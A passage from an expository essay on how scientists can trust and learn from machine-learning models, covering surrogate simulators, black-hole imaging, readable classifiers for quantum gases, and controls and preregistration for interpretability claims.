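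Both pendulum formulas meet this definition. Newton's mechanics gives $9.8\sin\theta$, and for small angles $\sin\theta$ nearly equals $\theta$. The derivation also shows that the short formula holds only for small angles, which the student could not have learned from her data.

The definition has a cost, which Rowan and Doostan accept. Nobody can derive a truly basic principle from anything more basic, so the most revolutionary discoveries are not interpretable when scientists make them. Gambhir and colleagues, by contrast, require a genuine discovery to be highly interpretable and highly explainable. They imagine that symbolic regression on gravitational data returns

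$$V(r) = -\frac{GMm}{r} + \frac{\alpha}{r^3}.$$

A physicist in Newton's time would have had to decide whether the second term meant that the program's measure of simplicity was faulty, the model was untrustworthy, or Newton's theory was incomplete. General relativity adds a term of this form for a body in orbit, but the physicist could not have told from the formula alone which explanation was right.

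The history of astronomy seems to favour Rowan and Doostan. Kepler completed his three laws of planetary motion in 1619. They were short and accurate, but he did not know why they held, and Newton derived them about 70 years later. If a discovery must be explainable in terms of deeper physics, Kepler's laws were not a discovery when he published them. The requirement suits a finished theory better than a newly found pattern.

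Kepler's laws also provide the best argument for keeping formulas short. Rowan and Doostan point out that scientists might one day derive a short equation from physical principles, but are very unlikely to derive a deep network, with its long chain of nested functions. Because Kepler's laws were compact, Newton could derive them and so support his new mechanics. The argument is much weaker for formulas that nobody expects to derive, such as one for the energy stored in a particular kind of rubber. It also assumes that simple principles lie behind the data, which Rowan and Doostan doubt is true of every system.

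So far, machine learning has helped particle physicists mainly by making their measurements more sensitive. Gambhir and colleagues say that explaining a model has "not yet" revealed anything new in their field.

### Copying a trusted simulator

A physicist who wants a surrogate already has the laws, or at least a simulation she trusts, but computing results with them takes too long. If each run takes 10 hours and her analysis needs 100,000 runs, the work would take 114 years on one machine. She could instead run the simulation 2,500 times, train a network on 2,000 of the results and keep the other 500 to check it.

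Suppose she chooses 500 settings at random from the range she plans to use. If the network's predictions for all 500 are within 1% of the simulation's results, she can be 95% confident that it misses by more than 1% for fewer than 0.6% of settings in that range. She doesn't need to know how the network computes its answers, because she wants to know what the simulation would produce and can check any answer by running it. If someone asks why a simulated galaxy formed where it did, she can look for the reason in the simulation's equations.

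This is why Gambhir and colleagues think that a surrogate's structure matters little. They still want physicists to connect its behaviour to known physics, because someone has to decide what to check. A random sample may contain few of the extreme cases where a force vanishes or a density becomes very high, and a physicist knows what should happen in those cases. The remaining 0.6% could also be a serious problem if her analysis focuses on rare events.

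Even a perfect surrogate reproduces the simulation's errors. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, describe a related failure. Francisco Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues used about a million simulated galaxies to train a model that estimates the density of matter in the universe from the properties of a single galaxy. It was accurate to about 10%. But a model trained on galaxies from one set of simulations, IllustrisTNG, failed on galaxies from another, SIMBA, and vice versa. Tests within one set of simulations would not have revealed the problem. To apply such a model to real galaxies, a cosmologist needs evidence that the simulation resembles them in the respects the model relies on. Sullivan calls providing this evidence reducing link uncertainty.

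### A telescope that needs software

Measurement is harder than copying a simulation because no one can look up the right answer. Doboszewski and Elder study the Event Horizon Telescope, a group of radio telescopes around the world that together have about the resolution of a dish as wide as the Earth. Each pair of telescopes measures how strongly the source's brightness varies at one scale and in one direction. There are few pairs, so many images fit the data and an algorithm has to fill the gaps using assumptions, such as that the image is smooth.

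The collaboration is also short of time. It published its first image of the black hole M87* in 2019 from 2017 data, and its image from 2021 data did not appear until 2025. It now observes for about a week a year, and planned extensions would raise this to about three months. Faster machine-learning methods are therefore attractive, although the collaboration had not used them for its official images when Doboszewski and Elder wrote. Doboszewski and Elder find that some parts of the work are opaque, but not the parts one might expect.

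| Part | Job | Opacity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard imaging algorithms | Turn the data into images | Not a serious problem |
| Plasma simulations | Help infer physical properties, such as mass, from the images | Serious for Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy |
| R2D2 and α-DPI | Make images, or estimate features such as a ring's diameter, more quickly | Inside their neural networks |
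| PRIMO | Makes sharper images | Little in the algorithm, but it learns from the plasma simulations |

The standard algorithms make only general assumptions about images. The collaboration ran several of them with many settings and compared the results. For both black holes, a ring appeared across the methods. The positions of bright spots on the ring varied between methods, so the collaboration did not trust those positions.

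The simulations of Sagittarius A* match observations less well. The collaboration tested them against eleven observed facts about the source, including its size, its brightness and how quickly it changes. None of the standard models matched all eleven, though two matched the nine that don't concern variability. Six more experimental models passed at first, but each failed at least one test after longer runs. Nobody can tell whether the physics is incomplete, one of the measurements is wrong, or the numerical methods are at fault. This part of the work uses no machine learning.

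PRIMO fills gaps in the data by combining patterns it learned from 30,720 simulated snapshots of black holes. Its algorithm doesn't use a neural network and is easier to follow than the networks in R2D2 or α-DPI. Doboszewski and Elder would nevertheless worry more about using it for Sagittarius A*, because the simulations it learned from don't match that source. Someone who judged the methods only by how easy they are to follow would miss this problem.

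### Calibration in place of explanation

Scientists learned to trust microscopes largely by using them on things they could check in other ways. Doboszewski and Elder think scientists can learn to trust an opaque algorithm in the same way, under four conditions. Its training examples must cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities. Researchers must keep track of the biases their choices introduce. They must test the algorithm in a domain they have already explored by other means. If they then want to use it beyond that domain, its results must agree with those of independent methods.

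A search for asteroids illustrates the first three conditions. Volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails in images from the Hubble Space Telescope, and researchers used these to train a network that then searched the whole archive. The network marked 2,487 possible new trails, and the researchers confirmed 1,701 of them, or 68%. Nobody had to know how the network recognized a trail, since people could look at each candidate. But almost a third of the candidates were not confirmed, so much of the reliability came from these checks rather than from the network. The checks also don't show how many trails the network missed.

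For black holes, researchers can make up a source, calculate what the telescopes would record, and see whether an algorithm recovers the source from that data. The collaboration prepared some of its standard algorithms with simple shapes, including rings, disks and pairs of blobs. An algorithm that turned a disk into a ring would fail such a test, regardless of how plasma actually behaves. In another study, researchers trained a PRIMO-like method on random blobs instead of simulated black holes. The method could still reconstruct images of black holes, though it had to combine more patterns.

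So calibration can substitute for explanation when the collaboration observes the same two black holes again at a resolution it has already used. If a fast network's output indicates that the ring around M87* has changed, the team can check by running the slower algorithms on the same data. It has no earlier images to compare with at higher resolutions. PRIMO's image of M87* is about twice as sharp as the original, and the added detail comes from correlations between coarse and fine structure in the simulations. Agreement with the earlier image is weak support for that detail, because PRIMO used the same 2017 data and took its range of masses partly from the earlier analysis. Doboszewski and Elder would not rely on the extra detail. PRIMO's developers also published a version of the image blurred to the telescope's normal resolution.

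Astrophysicists also cannot learn from calibration why their plasma simulations fail. To fix the simulations, they need to understand how the simulations work so that they can find which assumption causes the mismatch. The same project can therefore include some black boxes that scientists can safely leave unexamined and others that they need to understand.

### Whether readability costs accuracy

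Physicists could avoid some of this checking if readable models performed as well as networks. Doboszewski and Elder report that some particle physicists expect a general trade-off between readability and performance, while Rudin thinks readable models can usually compete if experts put in the extra work. *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (Spielman and Zwolak, 2026) compares the two kinds of model on images of Bose–Einstein condensates, clouds of atoms so cold that they behave as a single quantum wave.

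Some of these clouds contain solitons, which appear as narrow dips in density and keep their shape as they move. The task was to sort images with one dip into three types: ordinary solitons, partial ones that cross only part of the cloud, and vortices. The readable model was an explainable boosting machine, which computes a score for each type:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

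Each $f_i$ is a curve showing how one feature raises or lowers the score, and each $f_{ij}$ shows how a pair of features does. The features came from fitting a simple dip-shaped curve to the upper and lower halves of the cloud, and included the dip's depth, width and position. The networks worked directly from the pixels. Balanced accuracy is the share of correct answers within each type, averaged over the three types, so rare types count as much as common ones.

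| Model | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Readable model | 92.2% |
| Readable model, with added vortex images made by symmetry | 94.3% |
| Simple network, average of ten runs | 78.3% |
| Network designed for solitons, best run | 87.0% |

The readable model clearly outperformed the networks, but the comparison favoured it. The labels came from an earlier classifier that used the same kind of fitted curve, so the readable model received much of the information that had determined them. The networks had to extract that information from the images, and Spielman and Zwolak had not tuned the networks' settings. The tests also contained only 13 or 27 vortices, so a single vortex could change the balanced accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points. The readable model's lead on partial solitons is more reliable, since there were about 160 of those.

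Spielman and Zwolak could also check the readable model against physics. It relied mainly on the dip's depth and asymmetry and very little on the one position they plotted, which makes sense because a soliton can occur anywhere in the cloud. The result is good evidence that readability need not reduce accuracy when physicists already know which features matter, but it offers little evidence about problems where the main difficulty is finding those features.

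They also compared methods for cleaning the raw images. Dust on the lenses creates interference patterns, which physicists remove by estimating what the laser light would have looked like without the atoms. One method adds together 24 template images in the right proportions. A deep network had only a slightly lower error, and tuning it meant testing more than 100 combinations of settings. The template method has nearly 4 million parameters, but people can look at each template and often recognize the diffraction rings in it. This counts against the view of Gambhir and colleagues that networks differ from classical models only in size. For physicists who want the overall shape of a cloud, the network's small gain is seldom worth the extra work. Those who study tiny fluctuations from pixel to pixel may need the network, because the noise in their images can be larger than the signal.

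## Testing whether an explanation serves its stated purpose

If we judge an explanation by its purpose, a researcher can choose a purpose that fits the results after seeing them. Suppose a team tests whether a cell model's attention reveals which genes regulate which, and finds that it doesn't. The team could instead report that attention reveals which genes tend to be active together, and call the method a success. Kitcher and Salmon similarly worried that van Fraassen's theory of explanation would let anything explain anything, because it doesn't restrict the choice of relevance relation.

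Such a team is more likely to succeed by chance. If a method is worthless, but each of ten possible purposes has an independent test with a 5% chance of a false success, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Other choices add to the problem, and *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) describes how they multiply. A dozen prompt wordings, six models and four randomness settings, for example, give 288 versions of one experiment. Interpreting a model involves similar choices about layers, baselines and thresholds.

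### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to follow the photographs. The analysis tested many small blocks of the brain separately and did not correct for those that would pass by chance.

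*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same idea to networks. A "dead salmon" is a case where an analysis finds an explanation in a system that doesn't contain what the explanation describes, such as an untrained network with random weights. The main experiments use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict something about the input from the activity of one layer. On 1,000 sentences from film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, distinguished positive from negative much better than chance. But none did significantly better than probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

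The test behind that result is simple. If $k$ of $B$ random networks score at least as high as the trained one, the $p$-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}.$$

If seven of 100 random networks match the trained one, the p-value is 8/101, or about 0.08. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least 20 random networks, and with exactly 20, none can match the trained one.

The trained models compared better with random networks on two other tasks. In identifying parts of speech, probes on BERT's middle layers beat those on the random networks, though by much less than they beat a simple baseline. In predicting the coordinates of places from their names, probes explained about 45% of the variance using only the token embeddings of Pythia-160m, the vectors this small model assigns to tokens before its first layer. Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained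 model's final layers did significantly better than that. So Pythia had learned something about geography in those layers, but much of what a probe could read was already in the embeddings.

A network with random weights can preserve a lot of information about its input. If the word "terrible" leaves a recognizable trace in a layer, a probe can learn to associate that trace with bad reviews. So it is true that someone can read sentiment from a layer of BERT, but the probe's success is not good evidence that training caused the layer to represent sentiment. The first claim needs a control with shuffled labels, and the second needs one with random weights.

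Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found a similar problem with sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Another language model described each feature and then used the description to judge which tokens activated it. For the larger models, the scores for these judgments were much the same whether the weights were trained or random. But features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in random models still responded to only one or a few. A feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe, so a high score is weak evidence that the model has learned anything complicated. The intruder test for the protein model Boltz-1 had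 the same weakness, since features could pass it by responding to just one amino acid.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and made part of the autoencoder random instead. These versions scored 0.87 for how easy their features were to describe, compared with 0.90 for normal autoencoders. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at detecting known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 at making precise changes to the model's behaviour. One of these versions let each feature's direction turn up to 37 degrees from its random start, which leaves room to learn a good deal in a space of 2,304 dimensions.

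Their test on artificial data is harder to dismiss. They generated data from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others, with about 20 active at a time. All four types of autoencoder they tried reproduced about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all of the recovered features were common ones, which is a problem for biologists who hope to find overlooked traits.

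Random-network controls test claims about what a model has learned. They matter less for a hypothesis about butterflies, because biologists can test it directly on butterflies. But if random networks suggested good hypotheses as often as trained ones, training would have contributed nothing to finding them.

### Declaring what an explanation estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and stating what it estimates. A researcher has to declare three things: a set of queries about the system, with weights $\mu$ for how much each one matters; a class $\mathcal{E}$ of explanations to consider, such as linear probes or small parts of the network; and a measure $D$ of how far an answer is from the truth. The error of an explanation $e$ is then

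$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q))\big],$$

where $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the system's real answer to query $q$ and $S_e(q)$ is the answer that follows from $e$. The best explanation is the one in $\mathcal{E}$ with the smallest error. If even that error is large, the researcher needs a different class of explanation. If several explanations tie, the target is not identifiable. Freiesleben and colleagues required the ideal predictor to fix the answer to a scientific question; here, the declared queries have to fix the explanation.

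The paper's smallest example is a network that copies its input to two internal units, A and B, and turns its output on if either is on. A fire alarm with two smoke detectors in one room and a single bell works the same way. Someone who has never seen the wiring might consider three explanations: only detector A rings the bell, only detector B does, or either can.

| Query | What happens | Only A | Only B | Either |
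|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is smoke | Rings | Rings | Rings | Rings |
| There is no smoke | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Press A's test button, no smoke | Rings | Rings | Silent | Rings |
| Press B's test button, no smoke | Rings | Silent | Rings | Rings |
| Disconnect A, smoke | Rings | Silent | Rings | Rings |
| Disconnect B, smoke | Rings | Rings | Silent | Rings |

If only the first two queries are declared, all three explanations have zero error. Preferring the simplest one would rule out the correct explanation and leave no way to choose between A and B. With all six queries, each single-detector explanation gets two answers wrong, and only the correct explanation has zero error.

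As long as some explanation in the class answers every query correctly, adding queries can only shrink the set of perfect explanations. A researcher therefore can't make the answer unique by removing queries, though she can by considering fewer explanations. For example, "only A" is automatically the unique answer if it is the only candidate.

Knowing what to test is harder in a neural network than in an alarm, where it is obvious which buttons to press. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) shows this even for networks tiny enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, the rule by which two switches control a staircase lamp. Many different parts of the network could compute XOR perfectly on their own, and the units in a single part could be interpreted in several ways. When the team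 set internal values by hand, more than one algorithm predicted the effects perfectly. Any of these explanations could be used to predict or control the network, but we still don't know how it computes XOR.

### What declaring a target cannot prevent

The framework paper acknowledges that a researcher can still choose the set of queries, the class of explanations and the measure of error so that a favoured explanation wins. It holds that none of these choices is correct apart from the purpose of the research. It only requires her to report what she chose, so that readers can treat a short list of candidates as an assumption and not as a finding.

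Preregistration is stricter because it fixes the choice before the results are in. Researchers publicly record their hypothesis and planned analysis, so reviewers can tell a prediction from an explanation invented afterwards. *Reproducibility* (2025) recommends it for AI research, where publication venues did not require it, but acknowledges that it can cause stress and make projects longer. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) considers the objections that it may bias a field against exploratory work and that people may register a hypothesis after they know the result. The second objection is serious for interpretability, since anyone can download a public model and quickly run the analysis before registering it. Registration is more convincing when the test needs data that nobody has yet, such as photographs of butterflies from another collection. Even then,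 a researcher can honestly register a prediction that is easy to meet, such as that probes will do better than guessing.

Controls can expose an analysis that would succeed on anything, but the researcher also chooses the controls. The sentiment probes looked impressive compared with guessing but unremarkable compared with random networks. Confidence sets list every explanation that the data have not ruled out, so they are good at revealing ties. For someone who has only observed the alarm with and without smoke, the set contains all three explanations. But even when only one explanation remains, it may answer a question that nobody needed to ask. These remedies make it harder to change the purpose unnoticed, but readers must still judge whether the purpose was good.

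### Evidence that could count against an explanation

For explanations of the world, Boge and Mosig demand a test outside the model. They compare untested explanations with the "just so stories" that critics complain of in evolutionary biology, where someone with enough ingenuity can invent a use for any trait. To yield scientific understanding, they argue, an explanation must predict something that a rival explanation predicts will not happen. They use a measure of how well a hypothesis $H$ explains an outcome $O$, which, leaving out background knowledge, is

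$$\frac{P(H \mid O) - P(H \mid \text{not } O)}{P(H \mid O) + P(H \mid \text{not } O)}.$$

Suppose $H$ and a single rival are equally likely at first, and $O$ has a probability of 95% if $H$ is true. If $O$ has a probability of 5% under the rival, the measure is 0.9, close to its maximum of 1. If $O$ also has a probability of 95% under the rival, the measure is 0, and observing $O$ does not support $H$.

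Boge and Mosig apply their standard to three medical studies. In one, heatmaps marked the regions that a network seemed to treat as tumour, and a second experiment that used staining to locate the tumour gave consistent results. This was a real test of what the network had recognized, but not of anything unknown about cancer. In another, heatmaps for tumours with faulty DNA repair highlighted the kinds of tissue that doctors already expected, so they led to no new prediction.

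They think only the third study fully succeeds. Feldmann and colleagues trained models to distinguish compounds that act on two particular proteins from compounds that act on one. In some compounds, Shapley values highlighted a caffeine structure, which suggested that this structure causes the compounds to act on both proteins. The researchers then searched the literature and found a 2008 study of a different class of caffeine derivatives that also acted on two proteins, an enzyme and a receptor.

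That finding counts against the idea that the models had picked up a quirk of their dataset, but other parts of the molecules may also be needed. A few compounds in the dataset contained the caffeine structure but had only one known target, and the models misclassified almost all of them. Unless those compounds have a second target that nobody has tested for, the caffeine structure alone is not enough to give a compound a second target. Searching for supporting studies is also a weak test, because laboratories are more likely to publish successes than failures. Boge and Mosig suggest a better test, comparing many varied compounds with and without the caffeine structure.

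### Signs that an explanation is true

Two research teams once analysed a network that had learned a mathematical task, and arrived at mechanisms that contradict each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, want general grounds for choosing in cases like this. They draw on several philosophical traditions to list explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. These are some of the main ones:

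| Virtue | How they measure it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The probability of the known data if the explanation is true |
| Precision | The average log-probability of the data that the explanation leads us to expect |
| Simplicity | The number of things it assumes, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that produces it |
| Being hard to vary | Whether any small change would improve its log accuracy minus its complexity |
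| Fruitfulness | The probability of new data if the explanation is true |

Precision is higher for explanations that rule out more outcomes. An explanation that allows ten equally likely outcomes has a precision of $\ln(1/10)$, or −2.3, and one that allows only two has a precision of $\ln(1/2)$, or −0.7. The second is riskier because eight outcomes that fit the first would refute it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the virtues to rate methods as well as single explanations. They worry that sparse autoencoders are too easy to vary, since researchers can keep adding features without a clear reason. They prefer compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a mathematical guarantee of a model's accuracy. A better explanation gives a tighter guarantee or a shorter proof. But nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees this way for much larger models.

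This approach conflicts with purpose-relative standards over whether usefulness is evidence of truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat success on a practical task as a kind of fruitfulness, and so as a sign of truth. The technician only needed to keep a warped bar away from a wall, so she was right to use a formula that falsely assumed rigid supports, but the formula's success was not evidence that the supports were rigid.

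The signs can also mislead. In the pendulum example, simplicity favoured the straight line over the sine, although the line was wrong at wide angles. Fruitfulness would have favoured the sine, but only after someone had taken measurements at those angles. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that virtues can conflict, as accuracy and simplicity often do, and they give no fixed rule for weighing one against another.

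Both standards can hold if the purpose determines the question and how much error is tolerable, and the virtues help to choose between rival answers to that question. The two contradictory mechanisms are rival answers to the same question, and no change of purpose could make both true of the same network. The bicycle analyst's two rankings answer different questions, so asking which is simpler or more precise would not help her. The standards conflict only for someone who thinks that virtues rank all explanations on one scale, or that usefulness is all that matters.

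### Useful actions and clear definitions

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, would judge interpretability work partly by whether its findings lead people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of some goal outside interpretability. They call such work actionable. They grade work by how precisely it specifies an action and how well that action has been tested. In one of their examples, researchers estimated how each training demonstration affected a robot's behaviour, removed the harmful ones, and got state-of-the-art results with a third of the data. By these criteria, the white patch on the butterflies' wings suggests a precise but untested action.

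Orgad and colleagues also want researchers to compare interpretability methods with ordinary alternatives, not only with each other. Sparse autoencoders have often failed to meet this demanding standard. Orgad and colleagues don't want to end exploratory work, and accept that some of it will become useful only later.

An action can succeed even if the explanation behind it is false. One control for the robot is to train it on a random third of the demonstrations. If that worked equally well, the robot's success could not be credited to the estimates. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues more generally that tests of usefulness, like other tests, need controls and margins of error. In science, the action is often another experiment, and a well-chosen experiment is valuable even when it refutes the explanation that prompted it.

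*Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field has worked in the wrong order, inventing methods before defining what they should achieve. The researchers used a language model to classify 617 papers on explaining models from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It classified 77% as proposing a new method, 11% as formally defining what an explanation should achieve, and 11% as including a study with users. The researchers answered a random sample of 25 of the model's questions themselves and agreed with it on 88% of them. That is accurate enough to show that most papers proposed methods, but the 12% error rate is larger than either 11% figure, so those two figures could be far from the true values.

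They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used such methods. Fifteen (44%) said that not knowing how to check the quality of an explanation was a problem. Eight (24%) had either not evaluated whether their explanations were faithful to the model or had assumed that they were. Eighteen had chosen a method partly because it was easy to use or well documented, while ten cited rigorous research behind it. Yet 26 said the methods had helped at least moderately. The sample is small, and people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer. The reported benefits are also hard to judge when so many respondents did not know how to check the explanations.

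One objection is that deep learning advanced by trial and error long before anyone had a theory of it. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that its methods could be judged by whether predictions improved, while explanations have no such clear measure of success. Their reply is convincing for explanations offered to the public in general terms, but less so where a science has its own way of checking results. For example, the mathematicians who studied knots had no formal definition of a good attribution and didn't need one, because they could prove the theorem.

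### A protocol

A scientist who wants to learn from a model could guard against these failures in six steps. Exploratory work can begin at step 5, since a hypothesis that passes a good test doesn't need to have come from a faithful explanation.

1. Before running the analysis, write down the claim, whether it is about the model or the phenomenon, and what decision depends on it. Register this publicly if possible. The team studying gene regulation could not then change its purpose unnoticed after a failed test.

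2. List the queries, the explanations under consideration and the measure of error. Include queries on which rival explanations disagree. Someone who only observes an alarm with and without smoke will never find out which detectors work.

3. Run the whole analysis again on a system that lacks what the claim describes. Use random weights for a claim about what training taught the model, and shuffled labels for a claim about what information a layer contains. The sentiment probes beat guessing but not untrained networks.

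4. Report every explanation that fits about equally well, and how many versions of the analysis were tried. If simplicity decides between them, treat the choice as provisional. The tiny XOR networks had many perfect explanations, and simplicity picked the wrong formula for the pendulum.

5. If the claim is about the phenomenon, name a rival explanation and find a prediction on which the two disagree. Test it on new cases, having said beforehand which result would count against the claim. The caffeine study compared its hypothesis with published successes, which left open whether the rest of the molecule mattered.

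6. Make the decision from step 1 both with the explanation and with the best simple alternative, and compare the results. Without that comparison, a robot that learns well from a third of its demonstrations might have learned equally well from any third.
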